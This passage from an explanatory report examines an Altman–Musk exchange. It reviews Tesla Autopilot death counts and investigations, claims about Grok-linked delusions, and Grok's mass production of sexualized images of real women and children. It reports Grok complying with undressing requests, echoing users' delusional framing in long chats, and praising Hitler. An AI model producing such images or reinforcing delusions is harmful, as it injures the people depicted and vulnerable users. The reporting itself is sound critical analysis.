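Two cases cannot show how common such delusions are among Grok's users. The BBC spoke to 14 people who said they had experienced delusions after using AI, and the Human Line Project had collected 414 cases from 31 countries, according to Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. Those totals cover several chatbots, so neither is a count for Grok.

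There is no clear record of a wrongful-death suit over a conversation with Grok. In August 2026 the US law firm Morgan & Morgan was advising families to keep chats and medical records if they believed Grok had contributed to a death (*Grok Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, 2026). This shows that the firm was looking for clients, but not that it had found a case. The suits that two state attorneys general have brought against Musk's companies concern Grok's sexualized images (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

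### Musk's claim that nobody has died because of Grok

In a deposition for his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified, "Nobody has committed suicide because of Grok," and added that "apparently they have because of ChatGPT", according to Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026). The transcript became public in late February 2026, but Particle.news's *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides* dates the testimony to September 2025. If that is right, Musk made this comparison four months before he told people to keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT.

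Musk holds the two chatbots to different standards. He treats deaths that families blame on ChatGPT as deaths it apparently caused, but takes the lack of public allegations against Grok as proof that it caused none. He could truthfully have said that he knew of no suicide linked to Grok. No one could know that there had been none, because families often discover the chats only after a death, if at all.

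OpenAI's lawyers had a chance to challenge this picture at the April 2026 trial. Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026) reports that Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the proceedings. But in the exchange that Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes, OpenAI's lawyer asked about racist and sexist material in Grok's training, which has little bearing on how Grok treats someone in crisis.

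### Why so few reported cases prove little

Liao and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok had 17.8% of the US chatbot market in January 2026, after a period of growth. ChatGPT drew about 71% of worldwide traffic to generative AI in late 2025. These figures measure different things, but they make it likely that people used Grok far less than ChatGPT during 2025. Most of the twelve deaths linked to ChatGPT by the time of Musk's warning occurred that year.

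Suppose people used Grok a tenth as much as ChatGPT, with the same risk per hour of use. Twelve deaths linked to ChatGPT would then correspond to an expected 1.2 linked to Grok. If the deaths were independent, the chance of seeing none would be e^−1.2, or about 30%. If Grok were twice as dangerous, the expected number would be 2.4 and the chance of seeing none about 9%. But if a death involving Grok were also only half as likely to become public, the chance would return to 30%. If people instead used Grok a quarter as much as ChatGPT, with equal risk and publicity, the chance would be only 5%, so the absence of known deaths would be stronger evidence that Grok is safer.

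Deaths linked to ChatGPT may be more likely to become public than deaths linked to Grok. A death is publicly linked to a chatbot only if someone finds the conversations, thinks they mattered and tells a reporter, a lawyer or the police. After the first suits against OpenAI, a grieving family would have been more likely to look for ChatGPT on a phone than for Grok. Research data is also skewed toward OpenAI's models. In the collection of chats behind *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o wrote 89.5% of the chatbot messages and GPT-5 wrote the rest.

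The two chatbots may also attract different people or different kinds of use. Someone who asks Grok about a post on X is less exposed to harm than someone who confides in ChatGPT every night. Nicholls and colleagues suggest that Grok's bad replies might also do less harm than the tests imply, because some are so theatrical that a user might not take them seriously. But they found that this protection largely disappeared in long conversations, where Grok adopted the user's vocabulary and tone.

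## Where does "more than 50" Autopilot deaths come from?

Altman's figure probably goes back to TSLAQ's *Tesla Deaths* (2024), a public database maintained by Tesla critics. It showed 51 Autopilot deaths in November 2024. An online encyclopedia article that relies on it gave 54 verified deaths in October 2025, three months before Altman's post. He named no source, so this is an inference from the numbers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, had counted far fewer. "More than 50" is a defensible count of linked deaths, but nobody has shown that Autopilot caused that many.

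### The counts Altman could have seen

| Count | Total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia article, October 2025 | 65 reported deaths, 54 of them "verified" | Worldwide, from January 2016 |
| TSLAQ's database, November 2024 | 51 deaths | Worldwide |
| NHTSA's investigation, closed April 2024 | 29 fatal crashes, with at least 32 deaths | US, January 2018 to August 2023 |
| The same, without the crashes NHTSA set aside | 14 fatal crashes, with at least 15 deaths | US, January 2018 to August 2023 |

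All four totals can include crashes with FSD as well as Autopilot.

The encyclopedia article fits Altman's wording best. A careful speaker would have used its count of verified deaths rather than reported ones and rounded 54 down to "more than 50". The volunteer-edited article describes only about 30 of the deaths individually, the latest from April 2024, and cites the *Tesla Deaths* website for the totals. The 54 and the 51 are therefore probably the same count at different dates. A critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *NHTSA Increases Official Report to 29 (out of 44) Deaths*, quotes an earlier total of 44 from the same website.

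NHTSA's figure is too low to be the source of Altman's "more than 50", and many people have misread it as a count of deaths. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) lists 29 fatal crashes among 956 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. Eighteen people died in the first 15 fatal crashes. NHTSA gave no combined death toll for the other 14, but at least one person must have died in each, so the total is at least 32 deaths.

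NHTSA then set aside 15 of the 29 crashes. In four the evidence was inconclusive, in four another vehicle was at fault, and in seven Autopilot was either not fully on or unrelated to the crash. In 13 of the remaining 14, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. Those 13 crashes killed 14 people. The other crash involved a test version of FSD.

Journalists took different numbers from this investigation. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* counted only the deaths in the frontal crashes. InsideEVs reported 13 deaths, apparently counting fatal crashes instead of deaths. The "over two dozen deaths" in NDTV's account of the exchange probably came from the investigation's figure of 29.

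### What "verified" means

TSLAQ, the group of critics behind the database, records deaths in crashes that involved a Tesla, whoever was at fault. The entries for 2025 include a crash in which a truck hit a parked Tesla. Separate columns show whether someone has claimed that Autopilot was on, whether the crash appears in the reports that carmakers must file with NHTSA, and whether the group considers the death a verified Autopilot death.

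*Tesla Deaths* often marks a death as "verified" on less evidence than an investigator's examination of the crash. In the November 2025 version, the entries for all eleven deaths marked as verified since early December 2024 list the number of a report that Tesla filed with NHTSA. For most of them, the database gives no other evidence that Autopilot was on. In one case, a car hit a telephone pole in California, and according to the database, NHTSA's data gave "Unknown" for whether an automated system was engaged. In another, a motorcyclist ran into a Tesla that had already crashed. Four entries from July and August 2025 contain little more than a month and a report number.

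The encyclopedia's editors wrote that NHTSA investigations or expert testimony had verified the 54 deaths. This probably overstates the evidence, since some of the verifications seem to rest on Tesla's reports alone. Those reports are still useful, because Tesla has no obvious reason to overreport deaths that occur with its systems on.

### One death in several counts

On 7 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic, killing the Honda's 82-year-old driver, Stephen Field. Police reported only that the Tesla had failed to stop. *Tesla Deaths* lists Field's death but does not mark it as involving Autopilot. Fourteen months after the crash, Lambert matched it to a report in which Tesla said driver assistance was engaged (*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, 2026).

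When Altman wrote his post, the database therefore listed Field by name as a Tesla death but not as an Autopilot death. One of its three anonymous Autopilot entries from July 2025 could be the same crash. If so, the database listed his death twice, and its Autopilot total already included him. NHTSA's count of 29 fatal crashes could not include his because it ended in August 2023.

### What Tesla must report

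Since 2021 NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), sets two conditions for cars with Level 2 driver assistance:

- The system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the moment it ended.
- The crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a vehicle hitting a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

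The 30-second rule prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before impact. It also covers crashes where the driver had been in control for up to 30 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels more than half a mile. The order also counts a system as engaged if the driver tried to turn it on and it did not engage. A company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the facts, whether it learned of the crash from a customer, a lawsuit or the news.

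Starting in June 2025, NHTSA relaxed some of the rules. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they need to update a report only when they learn something new. For Level 2 systems, they no longer have to report a crash just because a car needed towing. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order. Carmakers must still report every fatal crash that meets the 30-second rule, so the changes should have had little effect on death counts.

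### Why "engaged" does not mean "caused"

A report under the order shows at most that the system was on, or had recently been on, when someone died. In Corona, California, in March 2023, a pickup truck ran a red light and hit a Tesla, killing the Tesla's driver. Three months later, in Turlock, a driver going the wrong way on a highway died after hitting a Tesla. Data from both Teslas indicated that driver assistance was on, but in each crash the other driver had made the obvious mistake. Near Gainesville, Florida, in 2022, a Tesla hit a parked truck, killing the Tesla's two occupants. Tesla's report indicated that Autopilot might have been on, but the state highway patrol concluded that the driver had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake.

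Some crashes in which the system did play a part may also be missing from the data. Tesla gets automatic crash data only if the car has mobile coverage and its antenna survives, and usually only if an airbag or similar device has deployed. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which Tesla had received no such data. In Colorado in 2022, a Tesla left a remote road and caught fire, and the fire destroyed its stored data. The surviving passenger said driver assistance had been on, but investigators had no data from the car to check this.

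NHTSA also noted that airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. Most crashes without an airbag deployment are minor, and many would not need a report anyway, so the flyingpenguin post is wrong that this figure shows over 80% of crashes are being hidden. The reporting gap is probably much smaller for deaths.

Reports can also arrive late. Tesla took seven months to report a crash in Arizona that killed a 71-year-old pedestrian, and NHTSA has been investigating how the company reports crashes. A carmaker that fails to report on time, fully or truthfully can face a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

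### What Tesla redacts

The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three parts of a report: the software version, the narrative of the crash, and whether the car was within its operational design domain (the roads and conditions the system was designed for). Tesla redacts all three in virtually every report, according to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* by Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles. Electrek found that Tesla had blacked out 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none of theirs.

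Tesla says the material is confidential business information and that the company would "suffer financial harm" if it became public. The order allows Tesla to make this claim, and NHTSA must keep the information confidential until its chief counsel has ruled on the claim. But the order also directs companies to keep such requests narrow. It's hard to see how almost every account of a crash could contain a trade secret, particularly when Tesla's competitors publish their own accounts.

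Tesla withholds the software version, so the public data don't show whether a crash involved Autopilot or FSD. Altman mentioned only Autopilot, but his figure may include deaths that involved FSD.

### Matching reports to named crashes

Electrek has been trying to identify the crashes in the redacted reports, which still show the city, month, type of car, road, speed and time. Its journalists convert the time to the local time zone and look for a matching fatal crash in local news. They also check that no other crash in that place and month could be the one in the report.

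By 15 October 2026, they had matched nine fatal crashes. The original news coverage of these crashes had not mentioned driver assistance.

| Place | What the public had heard | What Tesla's report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | A car left the road and hit a park pool, possibly after a medical episode | System engaged at 104 mph |
| Lake Mary, Florida | A truck hit a car that had stopped on a highway for no known reason | System engaged at 0 mph |
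| Mesa, Arizona | A vehicle hit a stopped car from behind at 3 a.m. | System engaged at 0 mph |
| Batavia, Illinois | A car turning left hit a pickup truck | System engaged during the turn |
| Moraine, Ohio | "A sedan" hit a motorcyclist | The car was a Tesla, with the system engaged |
| Buena Vista Township, New Jersey | A Tesla failed to stop and hit Field's car | System engaged at 4 mph |
| Vinemont, Alabama | A car left the road, hit two trees and burned | System engaged at 55 mph |
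| Pattonsburg, Missouri | A car "veered off" a highway | System engaged at 73 mph |
| Vineland, New Jersey | A driver "lost control" and crossed the median | System engaged |

The matches look convincing because so many details have to agree, and the Vineland crash is a good test of the method. Electrek noticed from the news that this crash was missing from the federal data, and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that it appeared in the next release.

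The causes are much less certain. The driver in Clute may have been ill. In Lake Mary and Mesa, it matters a great deal whether the system or the driver stopped the car, and the redacted narratives might show which did. Electrek thinks the left turn in Batavia and the stop sign in Buena Vista Township suggest that those cars were using FSD. This is plausible because Tesla intended Autopilot mainly for highways, but only the hidden software version could confirm it.

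Adding these nine deaths to the encyclopedia's 54 would count some people twice. By November 2025, *Tesla Deaths* had already marked the Pattonsburg death as verified, although it placed the crash in Virginia. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that an ongoing investigation had identified another three.

### Crash totals in 2025 and 2026

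The number of reported crashes has risen quickly. Electrek combined NHTSA's current data with its archive and kept only the latest version of each report. Anderson, in *Tesla Hits a New Record for Autopilot and FSD Crashes*, gives the resulting totals for Tesla's driver-assistance systems:

| Period | Reported crashes |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 157 |
| 2025 | 1,043 |
| First half of 2026 | 826 |
| May 2026 alone | 207 |

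*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that July 2026 set another record, with 236 crashes, four of them fatal. By October the total since 2019 was nearly 4,000, about 85% of all industry reports. Counts for the latest months tend to be too low at first. Later reports added 139 crashes to a May figure that Electrek had considered final.

These totals don't show that Tesla's systems have become more dangerous, because crashes can increase as people drive more miles with driver assistance, even if each mile becomes safer. NHTSA warns that it has not adjusted the counts for the number of cars or the distance they travel, and it does not require companies to supply those figures. Tesla's share of the industry's reports also depends partly on how it learns of crashes. Its cars transmit crash data automatically, so it learns of more crashes than a company that waits for customers to call.

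## Why do people die in cars driving on Autopilot?

In the fatal Autopilot crashes that US investigators have studied most closely, the system drove well enough that the driver stopped watching the road, then encountered something it could not handle. Neither the car nor the driver braked. Other people's mistakes also contributed, as did a broken crash barrier in one case.

Altman said Autopilot was "far from a safe thing" to release. Two federal agencies concluded that Tesla did too little to keep drivers attentive, which supports his remark as a criticism of the design. But neither agency found that people die more often with Autopilot than without it, so their findings do not show that releasing it increased deaths overall.

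### What Autopilot senses and controls

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds the speed the driver has set, slows down behind a slower vehicle and speeds up again once the lane is clear. Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Teslas of the late 2010s used a forward camera and radar to detect lane lines and vehicles, and ultrasonic sensors to detect objects close to the car. Software used these signals to predict the path of the lane, then sent commands to the steering, brakes and motors.

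Forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking are separate features that work whether or not Autopilot is on. Tesla designed them mainly to recognize vehicles ahead in the same lane, so the driver had to deal with a truck crossing the road or the end of a concrete barrier. This was normal at the time. When NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, none reported that its emergency braking could handle crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016.

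Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* explains that drivers can use Full Self-Driving (FSD) even on quiet residential streets. But Tesla has the same problem keeping drivers attentive with FSD as it does with Autopilot.

### How the car checked attention

For years, Autopilot checked whether drivers were paying attention by measuring torque, the slight turning force a hand puts on the steering wheel. If it detected none for long enough, it displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one, and finally slowed the car to a stop. Touching the wheel reset the sequence.

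In early 2016, Autopilot's software gave its first warning after a driver's hands had been off the wheel for one to five minutes at speeds above 45 mph. At lower speeds it gave none, except on some curves. Tesla has shortened these intervals several times. By early 2020, a driver at 90 mph got a warning after 10 seconds, in which the car travels a quarter of a mile. A driver at 25 mph got one after 60 seconds. European rules required a warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla said its cars there complied, so it could also have warned American drivers sooner than 60 seconds but chose not to.

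Torque is also a poor measure of attention. A driver can hold the wheel while reading a phone, or watch the road carefully while touching the wheel too lightly to register. Cadillac's rival system used a better method in its 2018 model, tracking the driver's head with an infrared camera on the steering column. Tesla wrote in 2024 that it now used cameras as well as torque.

### Where drivers could switch it on

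In the 2016 owner's manual, Tesla wrote that Autosteer was only for "highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". On a limited-access road, vehicles join and leave by ramps, so nobody should turn across the car's path. But the software let drivers use Autosteer on almost any road where the car could detect lane markings.

Tesla could have used the car's map data to keep Autopilot off roads outside its operational design domain. The car already used that data to distinguish types of road and set different maximum speeds for Autopilot on them. It allowed at most 5 mph over the speed limit on a road without a central divider, and up to 90 mph on a divided highway, even where cross traffic was possible.

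### Joshua Brown, 7 May 2016

Joshua Brown, a 40-year-old former Navy SEAL, died near Williston, Florida, while driving his Tesla Model S from one job to the next. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not regulate carmakers, used the car's data to reconstruct the journey in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

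| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 41 minutes | Brown's trip begins in Cedar Key |
| 6.2 minutes | He turns Autosteer on again after slowing almost to a stop |
| 1 minute 51 seconds | He sets the speed to 74 mph, where the limit is 65. This is his last recorded action |
| 1 minute 35 seconds | From now on, the car detects no vehicle ahead |
| Up to 10.4 seconds | Brown and an oncoming truck driver can see each other's vehicles |
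| 0 | The truck has turned left across the highway, and the Tesla hits its trailer at 74 mph |

The car passed under the trailer, which tore off its roof, and traveled about 910 feet before stopping. The car had given no collision warning, and neither it nor Brown had braked or steered away.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip but detected Brown's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds in total, and once it went nearly six minutes without detecting them. It displayed seven warnings, six of which escalated to a chime. Brown responded enough to keep the system running, but the warnings did not keep his attention on the road. Investigators could not determine what he was doing instead.

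The figure of 10.4 seconds is an upper limit. A witness said the Tesla had already come over the crest of a hill when the truck began to turn, so Brown would have had less time to realize the truck was crossing. But the NTSB concluded that either driver could still have prevented the crash.

Police cited the truck driver for failing to give way. He had used marijuana at some point, but tests could not show whether it still affected him. The NTSB named his failure to yield and Brown's inattention due to overreliance on automation as the probable cause. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting Brown disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that Autopilot had "worked as designed" but gave the driver "far too much leeway", according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Says Tesla Automation Contributed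 to 2016 Fatal Florida Crash* (2017).

NHTSA had closed its own investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect. It covered 43,781 cars and examined whether emergency braking and Autopilot worked as designed, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017). The two agencies' conclusions are compatible, because a system can work as designed and still be dangerous if its engineers expected drivers to stay more attentive than they can remain.

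### Walter Huang, 23 March 2018

Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple software engineer, was commuting to work in his Tesla Model X when it hit the end of a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) describes the last ten seconds in detail.

| Time before impact | Distance | What happened |
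|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 seconds | – | The Tesla follows another car at about 65 mph |
| 5.9 seconds | 560 feet | Autosteer turns left, towards the paved triangle between the highway and an exit lane |
| 3.9 seconds | 375 feet | The Tesla is inside the triangle and no longer detects a car ahead. It starts to accelerate from 62 mph towards the set speed of 75 |
| 0 | 0 | It hits the barrier at 71 mph |

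Brown's car had failed to detect an obstacle, but Huang's steered towards one and then sped up. Tesla had designed the cruise control to accelerate when the lane ahead seemed clear. The steering error is harder to explain. The line on the right of the triangle had faded, and Tesla's engineers suspected that Autosteer had briefly lost track of the lane or followed the stronger line on the left.

Huang did not brake or steer, although he had a clear view of the barrier. A game was active on his phone, and data use in the minutes before the crash was consistent with playing online. The records could not show whether he was holding the phone, and his wife said he never played while driving. But the same game had been active during his commute on each of the four previous days. The NTSB concluded that the game had most likely distracted him.

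In the last minute before the crash, Autopilot detected no hands on the wheel 43% of the time but gave no warning. On that kind of road, the software allowed three minutes of hands-off driving before the first warning.

Huang also knew about the problem at this interchange. On two earlier commutes, on 27 February and 19 March, Autosteer had turned left at what appears to be the same place, and Huang had corrected it within two seconds. After the second incident he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". This can be read as evidence that he was careless, since he had every reason to watch the road there. It also shows that a warning may achieve little, because even a driver who had experienced the fault did not stay alert four days later.

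The NTSB concluded that Huang would most likely have survived if the metal cushion at the end of the barrier had been working. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier at more than 75 mph, and its driver survived. The highway patrol had not reported the damage, and the state's road agency was slow to replace the cushion.

The board named Autopilot's steering error as a probable cause, along with Huang's distraction and overreliance on the system. It said the car's ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed to the crash. After Brown's death, it had asked Tesla to monitor drivers better and to restrict Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. In 2020 the board classified Tesla's response to both recommendations as unacceptable.

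### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

In 2021, after Teslas had hit emergency vehicles at the roadside, NHTSA began the broader investigation in which it counted 29 fatal crashes among 956. Its staff used video and data from the cars where they could, but for many of the later crashes they relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions. NHTSA sorted the crashes as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
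|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver seems to have turned Autosteer off by accident | 111 | 0 |
| A test version of FSD was involved | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Unclear evidence, another vehicle at fault, or Autopilot unrelated or not fully on | 377 | 15 |

The frontal crashes were the deadliest by far, because the cars often hit things at high speed and neither the driver nor Autopilot reacted properly. Some of them closely resembled Brown's. In July 2023, seven years after Brown died, a Tesla on Autopilot hit the side of a truck that was turning across a highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The NTSB had investigated a similar death in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019.

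Investigators could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of the frontal crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact (about 480 feet at 65 mph). In 19 of those 59, it was visible for ten seconds or more. The driver had less than two seconds in only eight of the 109 crashes.

Most drivers did little with that time. In 135 crashes with suitable data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered less than a second before impact or not at all. The sample excludes drivers who noticed a hazard and stopped in time, so these percentages do not measure how often Autopilot users in general are inattentive. NHTSA also gave no matching figures for drivers without Autopilot, some of whom also react too late.

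These drivers had passed Tesla's own attention checks, which worked as intended, yet they hit things they should have seen. That is strong evidence that the checks were inadequate, regardless of how often other cars crash.

Other crashes happened after drivers overrode Autosteer by accident. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody was steering it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. Autopilot resisted drivers' steering adjustments and then switched off, whereas other carmakers' systems allowed them and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought Autopilot's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all.

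NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with a system that did so much of the driving. It also criticized the name "Autopilot" for suggesting that the driver is not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist". NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concluded that the mismatch between attention checks and automation had created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do. It found that foreseeable misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

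### Automation complacency

Automation complacency is the loss of attention in people whose only task is to supervise a machine that usually works. The NTSB cites research going back to 1993 which found that people are poor at monitoring automation and may respond badly when it fails after a long period of reliability. A 2018 study found that drivers often disengaged while the car was driving itself, sometimes briefly and sometimes for long periods.

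A better system can therefore be more dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a system makes 200 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and drivers fail to correct 1% of them, causing two crashes. Engineers then reduce the mistakes to 20. If drivers relax so much that they miss 20% of these, there will be four crashes. If they miss only 5%, there will be one. Tesla therefore can't establish that an update makes driving safer by counting the software's mistakes alone.

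Complacency also depends on design. In a NHTSA study that the NTSB cites, drivers stayed more attentive when they were prompted after two seconds of disengagement rather than seven. Combining a visual warning with a sound or vibration worked better than using one signal. So a carmaker can reduce complacency without abandoning driver assistance.

Drivers also get distracted without Autopilot. In 2018, nearly 10% of US drivers were using a phone at any given moment in daylight, and crashes involving distracted drivers killed 3,166 people in 2017. Huang might have played his game in an ordinary car too, but he would have had to keep steering, and a long lapse would soon have sent the car out of its lane. With Autopilot, a driver can look away repeatedly without anything happening, which makes the habit seem safe.

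### The recall and later investigations

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of all its cars with Autopilot, about two million vehicles. In the filing, it accepted that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update meant to make the warnings more effective and show drivers more clearly whether Autosteer was on.

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a new inquiry, called a recall query, into whether the update worked. The recall is therefore poor evidence that Tesla had solved the problem, but it does show that the company had formally acknowledged a weakness in a system it had sold since 2015.

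In October 2024, NHTSA also opened an investigation into FSD after crashes in sun glare, fog and other poor visibility, one of which had killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened another into reports that cars using FSD had run red lights and broken other traffic laws. These investigations concern how the software drives as well as whether the driver pays attention, because FSD drives through intersections and in other situations that Tesla did not design Autopilot for.

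NHTSA closed a separate investigation without a recall, citing a low demonstrated danger to drivers. The investigation concerned Teslas that braked suddenly for no apparent reason while driver assistance was on. The agency noted that it had not ruled out a defect.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla argues that the driver is always in control. Drivers are told they are responsible, agree to supervise the system and can switch it off at any time. The company attributes the crashes reported in the press to "significant driver misuse" and says its technology prevents far more crashes than it causes.

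Tesla is right that a Level 2 system leaves the driver responsible, and Brown and Huang both failed to heed warnings. But the design is still open to criticism, because if a carmaker can predict that many drivers will stop paying attention, it can reduce the danger by monitoring them better, even if every one of them has promised to watch the road. Tesla's claim that Autopilot has safety benefits "on all road classes" when used properly is also hard to reconcile with its earlier manual, which told drivers to use Autosteer only on certain roads.

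Tesla's claim that Autopilot prevents crashes is a stronger defence of its decision to release the system. If Autopilot saved more people than it killed, then, as Tesla says, more people would have died without it. Investigations of individual crashes cannot test this because they only cover crashes that happened. Even if Tesla is right, it could have released the same system with stricter checks, so Altman's criticism would still have some merit.

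### Martha Avila, June 2026

Martha Avila's death in Texas is harder to classify. She was standing inside her home when a Tesla Model 3, reportedly with driver assistance on, ran off the street and crashed into the house. According to Marquette Law School, the driver was not intoxicated, and local police and NHTSA both opened investigations.

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI software, wrote on X that the car had been going 73 mph. He said the driver had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator. If so, the driver was commanding the car to accelerate, rather than passively failing to notice its mistake, and most of the responsibility would seem to be his.

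But his reason for pressing the pedal matters, because each possible explanation would suggest a different lesson about the system. He may have pressed it deliberately, or he may have mistaken it for the brake, as drivers of ordinary cars sometimes do. He could also conceivably have been reacting to something FSD had done, or expecting the car to stop itself. None of these explanations had been established when Marquette Law School wrote about the crash.

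Another question is why the car did not brake. The driver was also pressing the accelerator in the 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides, and Tesla says the car displayed the message "Cruise control will not brake." It usually makes sense to let the driver override the software, since the software may be wrong, but this is less clear when the accelerator is fully pressed and the car is leaving the road and heading for a house.

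The car's data could settle much of this by showing when FSD was on, when the driver pressed each pedal and whether the car detected the house. Elluswamy's post gives only Tesla's summary of that data, and Tesla has an interest in the conclusion.

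## What went wrong with Grok's image generation?

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images, and Grok posted the results publicly. X made this easy by letting anyone edit a stranger's photo without permission and by filtering very little. The best estimates are that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women in nine days, and about 3 million sexualized images of all kinds in eleven days. X tightened its rules on 8 and 14 January 2026, but journalists could still get such images from Grok in February. The main British and EU investigations were still open in late 2026.

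### The decisions Altman could have meant

Reporters assumed Altman meant the images when he referred to "some of the Grok decisions," because the images were in the news. In the ten days before his reply, three countries had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The word "decisions" also fits, because X and xAI chose to release the editing tool and left it open to everyone for more than a week after the complaints began.

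Altman used the plural, so he may also have had other Grok controversies in mind. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorized change to its instructions. In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI also released a flirtatious companion called Ani that month, and a "spicy" mode for sexual videos soon afterwards.

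### How users made the images

Grok has a public account on X. A user could reply to someone else's photo, tag the account and write a request such as "put her in a bikini". Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread, where the woman and her followers could see it.

The technology site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would remove women's clothes in this way, so xAI had more than seven months' warning. On 29 December X added a feature for altering real photos, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Two days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than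 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many. Musk's posts probably contributed to the increase, but the new feature was added at almost the same time, so the two effects can't be separated using these figures.

Three product choices made the abuse easy. One was letting people summon Grok in public replies. *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the non-profit AI Forensics (Bouchaud, 2026), examined 50,000 posts that tagged Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person tagging Grok had not written the original post. These figures include every use of Grok, such as factual questions, and only about a quarter of the posts, or somewhat more, asked for an image. Still, people clearly used Grok mostly by tagging it under other people's posts.

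X also didn't require consent from the person who posted a photo or the person in it. Bouchaud describes teenagers who posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, such as to be shown as a ballerina. Other users then replied with their own requests, including for a bikini and an explicitly sexual pose, and Grok complied in every example he lists.

The third choice was weak filtering. A company can check the wording of a request, the photo to be edited, and the finished picture before anyone sees it. Requests as blunt as the ones Bouchaud found should have failed the first check, and a photo of a small child should have failed the second. He also found Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda among the images, so the filtering was weak for non-sexual content too.

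Some of this seems to have been deliberate. InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026) reports that, according to lawyers for a British member of parliament who is suing xAI, Grok's hidden instructions placed no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. The instructions also barred Grok from helping with crimes. An instruction about fiction doesn't explicitly permit edits of real people, but it requires Grok to distinguish them from fictional characters. xAI also had few people working on the problem. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

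### How many images Grok made

Several groups tried to measure the flood, and they counted different things.

Bouchaud gathered 20,000 of Grok's images and used a Google model to describe each one, then checked 100 by hand. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who tracked the account for 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times, took the total of 4.4 million images from a company that collects posts on X. They ran 525,000 of the images through one AI model to detect women and another to classify whether an image was sexual, and reviewed a selection by hand.

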